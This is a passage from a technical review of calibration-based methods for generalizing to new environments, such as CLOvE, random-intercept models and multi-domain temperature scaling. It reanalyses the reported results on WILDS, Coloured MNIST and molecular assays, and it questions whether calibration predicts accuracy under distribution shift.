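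Wald and colleagues first trained networks with ERM, IRM and a third method, which was Group DRO for CivilComments and DeepCORAL for the other datasets. Group DRO minimizes the loss in the worst environment, and DeepCORAL penalizes differences between environments in the means and covariances of the network's features. The researchers then applied naive calibration, robust calibration or CLOvE to each trained network, and repeated the whole procedure with four random seeds. The table gives the average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation over seeds in brackets. For FMoW it is the accuracy in the worst region.

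| Dataset | Original training | Original | Naive | Robust | CLOvE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | ERM | 66.7 (14.4) | 71.2 (8.9) | 71.2 (8.6) | 75.8 (4.9) |
| Camelyon17 | DeepCORAL | 72.4 (4.4) | 76.0 (5.4) | 76.8 (6.5) | 80.0 (3.9) |
| Camelyon17 | IRM | 70.9 (6.8) | 73.3 (6.6) | 73.4 (6.9) | 74.0 (6.1) |
| FMoW | ERM | 32.6 (1.6) | 33.1 (2.1) | 37.2 (3.5) | 44.2 (1.8) |
| FMoW | DeepCORAL | 31.7 (1.0) | 31.8 (1.0) | 33.9 (1.6) | 40.1 (0.9) |
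| FMoW | IRM | 31.3 (1.2) | 31.8 (1.6) | 34.4 (1.5) | 42.2 (1.4) |
| CivilComments | ERM | 63.7 (2.6) | 77.0 (0.5) | 79.0 (0.8) | 80.4 (0.7) |
| CivilComments | Group DRO | 71.7 (0.7) | 76.2 (1.3) | 78.5 (0.8) | 80.1 (0.3) |
| CivilComments | IRM | 40.6 (16) | 69.0 (1.3) | 68.9 (1.3) | 68.5 (2.0) |

CLOvE improved on the original network in all nine rows and had the highest accuracy in eight. For CivilComments, the paper states an average improvement of 21.5%, but its table shows an improvement of 17.7 percentage points for CLOvE and smaller improvements for the other two methods.

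CLOvE did not apply to PovertyMap, a regression task, because MMCE requires predictions that are either right or wrong. Wald and colleagues instead used isotonic regression and measured the correlation between predicted and actual wealth. Robust calibration raised it from 0.832 to 0.834 for ERM, from 0.832 to 0.837 for DeepCORAL and from 0.735 to 0.815 for IRM. The gains for ERM and DeepCORAL are smaller than the spread between seeds. The gain for IRM is larger, but the correlation had a standard deviation of 0.117 across the original IRM networks. A monotone transformation of the predictions can increase this correlation by straightening a curved relation between predictions and outcomes, so it can improve even if the network uses the same features.

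Wald and colleagues also tested larger and case-sensitive versions of the language model BERT on CivilComments. CLOvE outperformed robust calibration by an average of 1.4 points and naive calibration by 3.1. The main text also refers to results on a fifth dataset, Amazon reviews, but the appendix does not contain them.

### Extra data and a new network

In the main text, Wald and colleagues describe CLOvE as fine-tuning the top layers of each network. According to the appendix, they fed the output of the network's last hidden layer (or, for BERT, an average over its last four) into a new network with three hidden layers. They trained the new network on the validation data, which the original network had not trained on.

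Using held-out data avoids the earlier problem of networks that fit their training data perfectly. But CLOvE then differs from the original network in at least three ways:

- it has learned from more data
- it has a new classifier on top
- it has a penalty for miscalibration

The tables compare CLOvE with the original network and with isotonic regression, but neither comparison isolates the effect of the penalty. Isolating it would require training the same three-layer network on the same validation data with λ = 0, which would have taken little extra work.

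Retraining the top of a network can help a great deal without any calibration penalty. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) took networks trained by ERM and refitted only the last layer on a small held-out set in which the spurious feature did not predict the label. This matched or beat specialized methods on standard benchmarks. Wald and colleagues do not describe balancing their validation data in this way, so retraining alone may have had a smaller effect in their trials, but measuring the difference would require a control retrained without the penalty.

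The problem is most serious for FMoW, where CLOvE gained 8 to 12 points and naive calibration gained almost nothing. The training images date from 2002–2013 and the test images from 2016–2018. Wald and colleagues list two validation sets, one of 11,483 images from the training years and one of 19,915 images from 2013–2016, but do not specify which they used for CLOvE. If they used the later set, CLOvE was trained on images closer in time to the test images than any used to train the original network. Ordinary retraining on those images might have produced much of the gain.

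The standard WILDS division of Camelyon17 uses three hospitals for training, a fourth for validation and a fifth for testing. Wald and colleagues instead used four hospitals for both training and validation, because CLOvE needs validation data from several environments. Their results are therefore not comparable with those of studies that kept the standard division. They report 335,996 patches of tissue for training, 60,000 for validation and 85,054 for testing. These add up to 481,050, but the paper gives the size of the whole dataset as 450,000. Either one of the numbers is wrong or the training and validation sets overlap, in which case some of the validation data was not held out.

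The runs by Zhang and colleagues on Coloured MNIST with frozen features provide a suitable control. CLOvE was far more accurate than ERM with the same features and training data, so the penalty caused the improvement. However, the penalty added nothing when the digit was a better predictor than colour. The penalty can therefore work as intended, but the WILDS tables do not show that it did there.

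### How much a better threshold could explain

Camelyon17 and CivilComments have two classes. For two classes, isotonic regression can change yes-or-no answers only by moving the threshold, as explained earlier. Its results therefore show how much accuracy was available without changing the features at all:

| Dataset | Original training | Gain from CLOvE | Gain from naive calibration | Naive gain as a share of CLOvE's |
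|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | ERM | 9.1 | 4.6 | 50% |
| Camelyon17 | DeepCORAL | 7.5 | 3.5 | 47% |
| Camelyon17 | IRM | 3.1 | 2.4 | 77% |
| CivilComments | ERM | 16.7 | 13.3 | 80% |
| CivilComments | Group DRO | 8.4 | 4.5 | 54% |
| CivilComments | IRM | 27.8 | 28.4 | 102% |

Given these shares, much less of CLOvE's gain needs to be explained by the removal of spurious features. The shares don't prove that half or more of the gain came from the threshold, because CLOvE may have reached its accuracy in another way. Reporting AUC would have helped separate these explanations, because moving a threshold does not change it.

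The meaning of the CivilComments gains also depends on the measure, which Wald and colleagues describe inconsistently, as average group accuracy in the table's caption and as worst-case performance in the text. If a classifier flags too many harmless comments, raising its threshold will increase its accuracy on all comments that mention an identity, provided most of them are harmless. A measure that also separated toxic from harmless comments would show that the same change lowers accuracy on the toxic ones.

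On FMoW, which has 62 classes, isotonic regression can change which class ranks highest. Robust calibration achieved between a quarter and two fifths of CLOvE's gain on this dataset.

### How certain the gains are

The FMoW gains and most of the CivilComments gains are far too large to be explained by the random seed, but the Camelyon17 gains are less certain. For the ERM networks on Camelyon17, the standard deviation over four runs is 14.4 points, so at least one run was 12 points or more from the average. If the runs with and without CLOvE were independent, the standard error would be 7.6 points for ERM's 9.1-point gain, 2.9 for DeepCORAL's 7.5-point gain, and 4.6 for IRM's 3.1-point gain.

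Each CLOvE network started from one of the original networks, so the runs were not independent. The gain within each pair could be much more consistent than one would expect from these standard errors, but the paper doesn't report gains for individual pairs. The ERM baseline was similarly unstable on Camelyon17 in *Context is Environment* (2023), with an average accuracy of 68.6% and a standard error of 7.8.

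Camelyon17 also has only one test hospital, so the result is a single observation of how well CLOvE transfers to a new hospital, and more seeds would not remove that uncertainty. All 85,054 test patches come from ten slides at that hospital, which the benchmark's designers chose because its images looked the most distinctive.

### The random-intercept model

Slavutsky and Blei later compared CLOvE with other methods in a paper that proposes an alternative to invariance. Their random-intercept model gives each hospital its own adjustment γₑ to the log odds, drawn from a normal distribution with variance σ².

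All patients from one hospital share the same γₑ, so the model computes their likelihood together. For hospital e it is

∫ Πᵢ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, γ) φ(γ) dγ

where φ is the density of the normal distribution. Training chooses the network's weights and σ to maximize the product of these integrals over hospitals. Slavutsky and Blei convert each integral into a differential equation that a computer can solve during gradient descent. Because γₑ can already account for a hospital's higher or lower rate of illness, the network gains little from features that merely identify the hospital.

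Averaging over the possible values of γₑ at a new hospital moves predicted probabilities closer to one half. With σ = 1.5, a patient whose log odds would be 2 at a typical hospital gets a probability of 0.81 instead of 0.88. The averaging never moves a probability across one half, so the yes-or-no answer depends only on the network's own output.

According to the paper's own analysis, the best possible prediction for a new environment is the frequency of the label given the input, averaged over all environments. ERM with cross-entropy estimates the same quantity. The calibration method and ERM would therefore make the same predictions if they had unlimited data from unlimited environments and a flexible enough network. Any advantage over ERM has to come from making better use of a limited number of environments.

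Slavutsky and Blei first tested the model in a simulation with 50 training and 50 test environments. It came close to the best possible result when each environment shifted the outcome by a constant. When the shift also depended on the input, the model was further from that result but still did better than ERM, IRM and a penalty on the variance of the loss across environments. They left out CLOvE because the outcomes were continuous.

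### Four molecular assays

For a test on real chemistry, Slavutsky and Blei used OGB-MolPCBA, a benchmark with 128 laboratory assays. The task in each is to predict from a molecule's structure whether it is active. The environments are groups of molecules with the same core structure, called a scaffold. They kept the four assays with at least 1,000 training molecules and at least 5% active ones. All methods used the same small neural network. Accuracy on new scaffold groups, with the spread over repetitions, was:

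| Assay | ERM | IRM | Variance penalty | CLOvE | Random intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 588342 | 0.810 ± 0.188 | 0.862 ± 0.070 | 0.806 ± 0.163 | 0.884 ± 0.031 | 0.908 ± 0.007 |
| 686979 | 0.790 ± 0.036 | 0.721 ± 0.151 | 0.721 ± 0.158 | 0.732 ± 0.092 | 0.828 ± 0.000 |
| 504332 | 0.649 ± 0.252 | 0.653 ± 0.186 | 0.663 ± 0.231 | 0.728 ± 0.219 | 0.866 ± 0.000 |
| 686978 | 0.654 ± 0.204 | 0.727 ± 0.030 | 0.693 ± 0.079 | 0.725 ± 0.045 | 0.771 ± 0.002 |

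CLOvE beat ERM by 7 to 8 points on three assays and did worse by 6 points on another. Each difference was smaller than the spread of at least one of the two methods. CLOvE was poorly calibrated on the new groups, with an ECE between 0.09 and 0.25.

The random-intercept model had the highest accuracy on all four assays, but its accuracy varied suspiciously little between repetitions. On two assays, it was the same to three decimals every time. Networks trained from different random starting points rarely have such similar accuracies unless they predict the same label for every molecule.

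The other scores make it possible to check this. Suppose a model gives every molecule the same probability q of being active, with q below one half. It then calls all of them inactive, so its accuracy A is the share of inactive molecules. If q is too low, its ECE is (1 − A) − q. Its Brier score is A(1 − A) + ECE², and its log loss is

−(1 − A) log q − A log(1 − q)

The next table computes both scores from the reported accuracy and ECE, and compares them with the scores that Slavutsky and Blei report for the random-intercept model:

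| Assay | ECE | Implied q | Brier score, constant q | Brier score, reported | Log loss, constant q | Log loss, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 588342 | 0.035 | 0.057 | 0.085 | 0.082 | 0.317 | 0.319 |
| 686979 | 0.093 | 0.079 | 0.151 | 0.149 | 0.505 | 0.508 |
| 504332 | 0.061 | 0.073 | 0.120 | 0.120 | 0.416 | 0.425 |
| 686978 | 0.129 | 0.100 | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.609 | 0.619 |

The match is very close, but on its own it would also fit a model that was equally confident in its "active" and "inactive" answers. Given the nearly identical accuracies as well, the most likely explanation is that the model classified almost every molecule as inactive, with almost the same probability. Its predictions would then have hardly any sharpness. The share of active molecules in the test data would show whether this explanation is right, but Slavutsky and Blei do not report it.

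If this is right, calling every molecule inactive is more accurate on all four assays than ERM, IRM or CLOvE is on average. A method can then gain accuracy by predicting "active" less often. This may explain CLOvE's three wins over ERM, so they are weak evidence that it found more stable features.

### Coloured digits and tumour images again

Slavutsky and Blei also designed a new version of Coloured MNIST. The label now depends on whether the digit is even or odd, and in one variant on colour too. These are the frequencies of a positive label in one training environment of that variant and in the test environment that reverses the effect of colour:

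| Environment | Even, first colour | Even, second colour | Odd, first colour | Odd, second colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Test | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

They report in charts that the random-intercept model came closest to the best possible accuracy in every test environment. They attribute this to the model keeping useful information about colour without relying on it too much. But accuracy cannot show that here, because in every environment most even digits have a positive label and most odd digits a negative one, whatever their colour. The best yes-or-no answer therefore never depends on colour, and a network that ignored colour completely would lose no accuracy.

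The random intercept has no obvious role in this test either. Half of the labels are positive in each environment, so there is no difference in rates for γₑ to model. The best σ would be close to zero, which would make the method almost the same as ERM. Its advantage over ERM probably comes more from training, which was a single pass through the data.

On Camelyon17, Slavutsky and Blei again report that their model had the highest accuracy and lowest log loss of the methods compared, including CLOvE. They used a network with two convolutional layers, whereas Wald and colleagues used one with 121 layers. The dataset has five hospitals, so the model had to estimate σ from at most four adjustments. Even if all four adjustments were known exactly, the 95% interval for σ would run from 0.6 to 3.7 times the estimate. This uncertainty in σ affects the predicted probabilities but not the yes-or-no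 predictions.

The weights for CLOvE and the other penalties were chosen by grid search in each experiment, but the paper doesn't specify which data were used to compare the settings. The choice of data can decide the outcome, as other groups' results on Coloured MNIST showed.

### Other trials

Wu and colleagues compared CLOvE with their own method, MC-Pseudolabel. CLOvE had a lower error than ERM on census incomes but no clear advantage over it on poverty maps. The income result is useful because CLOvE and ERM had the same data and the same number of random settings to choose from, unlike in the WILDS trials.

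*Class Distribution Shifts in Zero-Shot Learning* considers data without environment labels. In face recognition, for example, each person is a class, and the people at a new site may differ in age or hair colour from those in the training data. Slavutsky and Benjamini create environments by drawing small sets of classes at random. If two of six people belong to a minority, they make up two thirds of the set in a fifth of all possible sets of three. A penalty that compares these sets can then discourage features that work only for the majority, even if the developer does not know which attribute matters. They report better results under shift in simulations and on real data. They recommend balancing performance rather than loss across the sets, because in this kind of task the loss can change a lot while performance hardly changes.

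Liu, whose synthetic test of naive calibration was described earlier, also examined how the number of training environments affects accuracy after naive calibration, but did not run CLOvE. Each of the ten datasets had four spurious and three stable features. Liu increased the number of training environments from one to ten and measured accuracy in five new environments. The correlation between the number of training environments and accuracy was at least 0.85 for six of the seven classifiers and 0.37 for the seventh, AdaBoost.

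Adding environments also adds data, so Liu repeated the experiment with the same amount of data from the first environment alone. Accuracy fell as data increased for logistic regression and the neural network, with correlations of −0.94 and −0.88, and the other classifiers showed no common pattern. This supports the idea that the variety of environments matters more than the quantity of data. It is weak evidence about calibration, because Liu did not repeat the experiment with uncalibrated classifiers. The correlations also don't show how large the improvement was.

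### Invariance methods against ERM

A penalty is useful only if it beats ERM with well-chosen settings, and for invariance methods in general this has been difficult. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* introduced a common test bed, DomainBed, and found in 2020 that no competitor did better than carefully tuned ERM on average over seven image datasets. ERM's own average depended on how the researchers chose its settings:

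| Data used to choose the settings | Average accuracy of ERM |
|---|---|
| Held-out data from the training environments | 67.0% |
| Each training environment held out in turn | 63.8% |
| Data from the test environment | 68.9% |

The range of five points is as large as many of the gains that papers report for new methods.

The WILDS trials do not meet this standard, because Wald and colleagues trained the original networks with the benchmark's default settings and did not search for better ones. Before calibration, their IRM networks were 4 points more accurate than the ERM networks on Camelyon17, a difference well within the noise. They were slightly worse on FMoW and much worse on CivilComments and PovertyMap. Part of the large gain from calibrating IRM on CivilComments therefore made up for a poor starting point. After CLOvE, the IRM networks were still 12 points behind the ERM networks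 on CivilComments.

Network size adds to the difficulty. *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* (2023) notes that IRMv1 can lose much of its performance in large networks, and compares variants designed to avoid this. The loss agrees with the theoretical result that models that fit their training data perfectly may be unable to satisfy any invariance condition.

Invariance methods still beat ERM on constructed data. *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025) reports accuracy on Coloured MNIST with reversed colours of 17.1% for ERM, 66.8% for IRM and 72.3% for a new version that adapts the training environments automatically. Ordinary IRM reached 72.2% when the researchers hand-picked environments where colour disagreed with the label in 20% and 80% of cases, instead of 10% and 20%. The improvement therefore came from more varied environments rather than a better penalty,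 and developers of hospital models can rarely arrange such variety.

Results on real data are less favourable. In the 2026 molecular trials by Slavutsky and Blei, IRM beat ERM by 5 and 7 points on two assays, tied with it on a third and trailed it by 7 points on the fourth. As with CLOvE, the difference on every assay was smaller than the spread of at least one of the two methods.

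## Does measured calibration track accuracy in new environments?

A developer must choose among several trained networks without any data from the new hospital. Developers usually choose by accuracy on held-out data from the training hospitals, which favors networks that rely on spurious features that work there. Wald and colleagues propose also using calibration in the training environments as a criterion. This requires no penalty or retraining, but it works only if well-calibrated networks also tend to be accurate in new environments.

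### Selection by average ECE

The selection rule has four steps:

1. Recalibrate every candidate, for example with isotonic regression.
2. Measure its accuracy and its ECE on held-out data from each training environment.
3. Discard candidates whose accuracy is below a threshold that the developer sets.
4. Pick the remaining candidate with the lowest average ECE.

Recalibration removes the harmless errors that all environments share. Wald and colleagues call this step crucial in their appendix but omit it when they describe the rule in the main text. The accuracy threshold excludes uninformative networks, such as one that gives every case the same score.

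The two-bit version of Coloured MNIST, where the digit is stable and colour reverses in the test, shows how the rule should behave. After recalibration on the pooled training data, the candidates would have these values:

| What the network uses | Average ECE in training | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit and colour (ERM) | 0.043 | 85% | 10% |
| Colour only | 0.050 | 85% | 10% |
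| Digit only | 0 | 75% | 75% |
| Nothing | 0 | 50% | 50% |

The rule picks the network that uses only the digit if the threshold is between 50% and 75%, but above that only networks that rely on colour remain.

Wald and colleagues applied the rule to 300 networks, 100 trained with each of ERM, IRMv1 and CLOvE. The network with the best validation accuracy scored 85.4% in the training environments and 11.0% in the test environment. With a threshold below 75%, the rule selected a network with 65.0% test accuracy. Test accuracy dropped sharply at higher thresholds, as expected from the table.

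The need for a threshold is a serious weakness. On Coloured MNIST the right value is known, because the benchmark's designers flipped a quarter of the labels. A developer with hospital data doesn't know how accurate the best stable classifier can be, and could set the threshold too high. On Coloured MNIST, requiring 80% accuracy would have led to a network that relies on colour.

### The correlations behind the rule

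Across the Coloured MNIST networks, average ECE had a correlation of −0.92 with test accuracy, compared with −0.59 for the IRMv1 penalty. These Pearson correlations measure how close the points lie to a straight line, so a penalty could rank the networks perfectly and still have a weak correlation. It is fairer to compare how well each quantity selects networks. In the original setting, the two did about equally well except at high accuracy thresholds, where the IRMv1 penalty ranked the ERM networks incorrectly. When the digit disagreed with the label in only 5% of cases, a setting in which IRMv1 has extra solutions, selecting by ECE gave the better network.

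The figure of −0.92 is limited evidence for ECE, because training accuracy may also predict test accuracy well, with a negative sign. In *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration*, Yoshida and Naganuma (2024) found a trade-off between training and test accuracy on Coloured MNIST for every method they tried. Wald and colleagues don't report the correlation between training and test accuracy, so it is unclear how much ECE adds. One advantage of ECE is that theory predicts the direction of its relation to test accuracy. On three other datasets, Yoshida and Naganuma found that training and test accuracy rose together, so a developer who had learned from Coloured MNIST to prefer networks with lower training accuracy would have chosen badly.

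Wald and colleagues also plot accuracy at the new hospital in Camelyon17 against average ECE at the training hospitals. Better-calibrated networks tended to be more accurate, but the paper gives no correlation coefficient. The plot mixes the original networks with their recalibrated and CLOvE versions. Recalibration is meant to lower ECE and can raise accuracy by moving the decision threshold. The CLOvE versions also had extra data and a new classifier. These changes could produce the pattern even if ECE were unrelated to which features a network uses. The original networks alone would be a better test, but there were only 12.

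### Choosing among saved versions of one network

Liu, Li and colleagues (*Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, 2026) tested a similar rule on a much larger scale. They did 540 training runs, using five methods on three image datasets, and saved 51 checkpoints (copies of the network at different stages) from each. Their rule keeps the checkpoints within half a percentage point of the best accuracy on held-out data from the training environments, then ranks them by log loss and a class-by-class version of ECE, without recalibrating them first.

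They developed the rule on one dataset, PACS. On the 360 runs from the other two, it changed results in the new environment as follows, compared with picking the most accurate checkpoint:

| Measure | Average change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (percentage points) | +0.21 | −0.06 to +0.50 |
| ECE (version with squared gaps, × 100) | −0.24 | −0.40 to −0.09 |
| Log loss | −0.030 | −0.048 to −0.012 |

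The probabilities improved slightly, but the gain in accuracy could be due to chance. Even the better probabilities may have little to do with invariance. In a separate comparison, Liu and colleagues fitted one temperature to each selected checkpoint using pooled data from the training environments. The rule's ECE advantage over choosing the most accurate checkpoints then almost vanished (4.99 against 5.00), and its log loss was slightly worse. This suggests that the rule had mostly selected checkpoints with less of the overconfidence that a single temperature can correct.

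The version closest to Wald and colleagues' rule ranks the eligible checkpoints by ECE alone. On PACS, it reached 80.2% accuracy in the new environment, compared with 80.4% for a random eligible checkpoint and 80.7% for the most accurate one. The differences are small and give no sign that low ECE identifies the checkpoints that generalize best.

The accuracy filter is essential. Without it, selection by ECE returned the checkpoint from before training in 94.4% of the runs on OfficeHome, which has 65 classes, and average accuracy was 2.6%. But the filter's half-point tolerance also limits which checkpoints the rule can select. On Coloured MNIST it would have excluded every network that relied on the digit, because such networks are ten points less accurate in training. The trial therefore shows that ECE helps little among nearly equivalent checkpoints, but it doesn't test the case where avoiding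 a spurious feature greatly lowers training accuracy.

Liu and colleagues also prove that no rule based only on training environments can always pick the more accurate checkpoint. If two checkpoints give different predictions for some input, a new environment could consist entirely of that input, and either prediction could be correct. Any selection rule, including one based on accuracy, therefore needs an assumption about how environments differ.

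### Equal ECE as a gauge of invariance

Yoshida and Naganuma used calibration to judge methods instead of individual networks. They compared ERM with five versions of IRM on Coloured MNIST, rotated digits, PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches) and VLCS (four collections of photographs). They measured invariance by the variance of ECE across environments, including the test environment. They take a low variance to mean that the network is equally overconfident everywhere.

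The table gives averages over the last three datasets, with ECE in percent. The final column shows the spread over three runs, as reported in the paper.

| Method | Test accuracy (%) | Variance of ECE | Printed spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.4 | 13.4 | 7.0 |
| IRMv1 | 78.1 | 31.1 | 3.1 |
| Information-bottleneck IRM | 76.8 | 9.4 | 3.3 |
| Bayesian IRM | 75.0 | 20.2 | 6.7 |
| IRM Game | 76.7 | 9.2 | 27.6 |
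| Pareto IRM | 75.5 | 17.0 | 10.1 |

Information-bottleneck IRM adds to IRMv1 a penalty on the variance of the network's features, to limit how much information they contain. Yoshida and Naganuma conclude that it comes closest to invariance. However, IRM Game, which trains a predictor for each environment and averages them, has a slightly lower variance. The printed spread of 27.6 for IRM Game is almost certainly a mistake, because it equals the sum of its variances on the three datasets (4.37 + 16.73 + 6.49 = 27.59). The average of its three spreads is 3.4, so the two methods are effectively tied.

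These figures can't show whether more uniform calibration across environments goes with higher accuracy, because Yoshida and Naganuma stopped training early to make the methods' test accuracies as similar as possible. Small differences remain, and IRMv1 has both the highest accuracy and the least uniform calibration.

The inference from equal ECE to invariance is also faulty. Invariance means that each score has the same accuracy in every environment. Yoshida and Naganuma subtract this accuracy from the confidence in each bin, assume that networks are overconfident in every bin, and conclude that ECE must be equal. But ECE averages over bins, and environments can fill the bins differently. Here are two classifiers that are overconfident at every score:

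| Classifier and hospital | Share of cases with confidence 0.6 | Accuracy at 0.6 | Accuracy at 0.9 | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1, hospital A | 50% | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.060 |
| Classifier 1, hospital B | 50% | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.060 |
| Classifier 2, hospital A | 80% | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.036 |
| Classifier 2, hospital B | 20% | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.084 |

Classifier 1 has equal ECE at both hospitals but isn't invariant. Classifier 2 is invariant, but its ECE is more than twice as high at hospital B. Comparing each classifier's calibration curves across the hospitals bin by bin would show that only classifier 2 is invariant.

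The assumption that networks are overconfident is also doubtful. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that current image networks tend to be underconfident on data like their training data. If a network is underconfident at one hospital and overconfident at another, its ECE can be the same at both, even though the same confidence score corresponds to different accuracy at each.

Yoshida and Naganuma argue that this matters little in practice, because the networks with similar ECE in training and test were nearly always well calibrated in both. This is partly arithmetic, since two ECE values below 0.03 cannot differ by more than 0.03. They also find that stronger IRMv1 and information-bottleneck penalties lower ECE in the Coloured MNIST test environment, but ECE is also linked arithmetically to accuracy. If a network is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus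 its accuracy, so anything that raises test accuracy without raising confidence lowers test ECE by the same amount.

### ECE from a single source of data

*Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues, 2026) tests whether ECE on the training data predicts how much accuracy a network loses on artificially corrupted photographs. It compares networks that differ in one training setting, such as the learning rate. The average rank correlation between calibration measures and the loss of accuracy was 0.36 for one architecture, and 0.04 and 0.09 for the other two.

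They also used each measure to pick a network and scored the choice from 0 (the smallest loss of accuracy available) to 1 (the largest):

| Criterion | Average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness (how much the loss rises when the weights change slightly) | 0.144 | 0.097 to 0.196 |
| Accuracy on clean validation data | 0.178 | 0.111 to 0.255 |
| ECE | 0.206 | 0.138 to 0.283 |
| Random choice | 0.394 | 0.360 to 0.426 |

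ECE was clearly better than chance but no better than ordinary validation accuracy. When Nakai and colleagues removed the part of ECE that training loss and training error could explain, its score worsened to 0.307. The study used only one training environment, so it concerns ordinary calibration. A small loss of accuracy also doesn't imply high accuracy, because a network that was poor to begin with has less accuracy to lose.

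Even on data like the training data, the relation between calibration and accuracy depends on which networks are compared. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, a network with 86.2% accuracy had a higher ECE (0.094) than one with 81.8% accuracy (0.038). *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compares a broad collection of networks and finds that more accurate ones tended to have lower calibration error. A correlation found in one set of networks, such as the 300 Coloured MNIST networks, may therefore not hold in another.

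### Whether calibration itself carries over

Multi-domain calibration could still be useful if it gave reliable probabilities in new environments, even without better accuracy. When only the inputs shift, *Expectation Consistency Loss* gives an exact condition for this. The frequency of illness at score s is the average chance of illness among the patients who receive that score:

P(ill | score = s) = E[P(ill | X) | score = s]

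Calibration carries over exactly when this average is the same in the new environment, which is the definition of invariance applied to the old and new environments. The distribution of inputs can change a lot without violating this condition. In the earlier smoking example, the classifier with separate scores for smokers and non-smokers meets the condition, and the one that gives everyone 0.3 does not.

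Gong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift*, used several domains to make calibration more likely to carry over. They sorted labelled images from these domains into clusters with similar features and fitted a temperature to each. A new image gets the temperature of the nearest cluster, or one that a regression predicts from its features. They also bound how far a recalibrated network's average loss can change between the calibration data and the new environment:

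change in loss ≤ √(Var(w) · E[loss²])

Here w is the density ratio of the new environment to the calibration data. In the smoking example, w is 1.6 or 0.4 and its variance is 0.36. If the new environment contains inputs unlike any in the calibration data, the bound becomes infinite. More varied calibration domains make this less likely. On OfficeHome, the method's ECE was 8.86 percentage points lower than that of earlier methods, which also needed unlabelled data from the new domain.

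*Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* uses domains instead of clusters and predicts the temperature by linear regression on the network's features. These are the results for one type of network (ResNet-50), with ECE in percent averaged over new domains:

| Dataset | No recalibration | One temperature | Predicted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted photographs | 6.9 | 5.7 | 4.6 |
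| Microscope images of cells | 26.2 | 13.8 | 5.3 |
| Landmarks | 11.4 | 10.8 | 9.8 |

The improvement on cell images is large, but ECE there was still almost twice the 2.9 measured in the training domains. The paper's theorem bounds the error in a new domain by the error in the training domains, plus terms that depend on how far the new domain's inputs are from the closest mixture of training domains. This fits the earlier result that calibration carries over to mixtures.

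Later results for simple recalibration are less encouraging. Liu and colleagues fitted a single temperature on pooled training environments, and ECE in the new environment improved in only 5 of 10 combinations of dataset and training method. *When Active Learning Fails, Uncalibrated Out of Distribution Uncertainty Quantification Might Be the Problem* (2025) finds that calibrating on familiar data can worsen uncertainty estimates on shifted data, especially if the model has overfitted.

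The guarantees for the temperature methods don't cover a spurious feature whose relationship to the label changes between environments. In the two-bit problem, the recalibrated ERM predictor has an ECE of 0.043 in both training environments and 0.64 in the test environment. The range of inputs is the same in all three, so a temperature that depends only on the input can't adjust for the change.

Temperature scaling cannot raise accuracy, but methods that change the network's features can improve accuracy and calibration together. In *Learning Clinical Representations under Systematic Distribution Shift*, Zhang and Li (2026) trained a network on records from three hospital systems, with penalties that discouraged it from encoding which hospital a record came from. At a fourth hospital system, the network had an AUC of 0.842 and an ECE of 0.039, compared with 0.819 and 0.055 for ordinary training.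 They used no calibration penalty, so the better calibration was a by-product. This is weak evidence, because they tested on only one hospital system and reported no variation between runs.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

If a network is calibrated in a new environment, its average confidence there equals its accuracy, so a developer can estimate accuracy from unlabelled cases. Using predicted temperatures instead of one temperature for all domains reduced the average error of this estimate in new domains from 4.0 to 1.7 percentage points for corrupted photographs, from 13.7 to 4.8 for cell images and from 9.4 to 8.1 for landmarks.

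*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten methods for predicting accuracy from unlabelled data, several of them based on confidence, on 1,444 networks and 29 shifted datasets. Most ranked performance well under artificial corruptions but generally failed under natural shifts, such as new camera locations or image styles. Labelling even a few cases from the new environment may give a better estimate of accuracy. With 200 labelled cases, the standard error for an accuracy of 80% is 2.8 percentage points, whatever the kind of shift.
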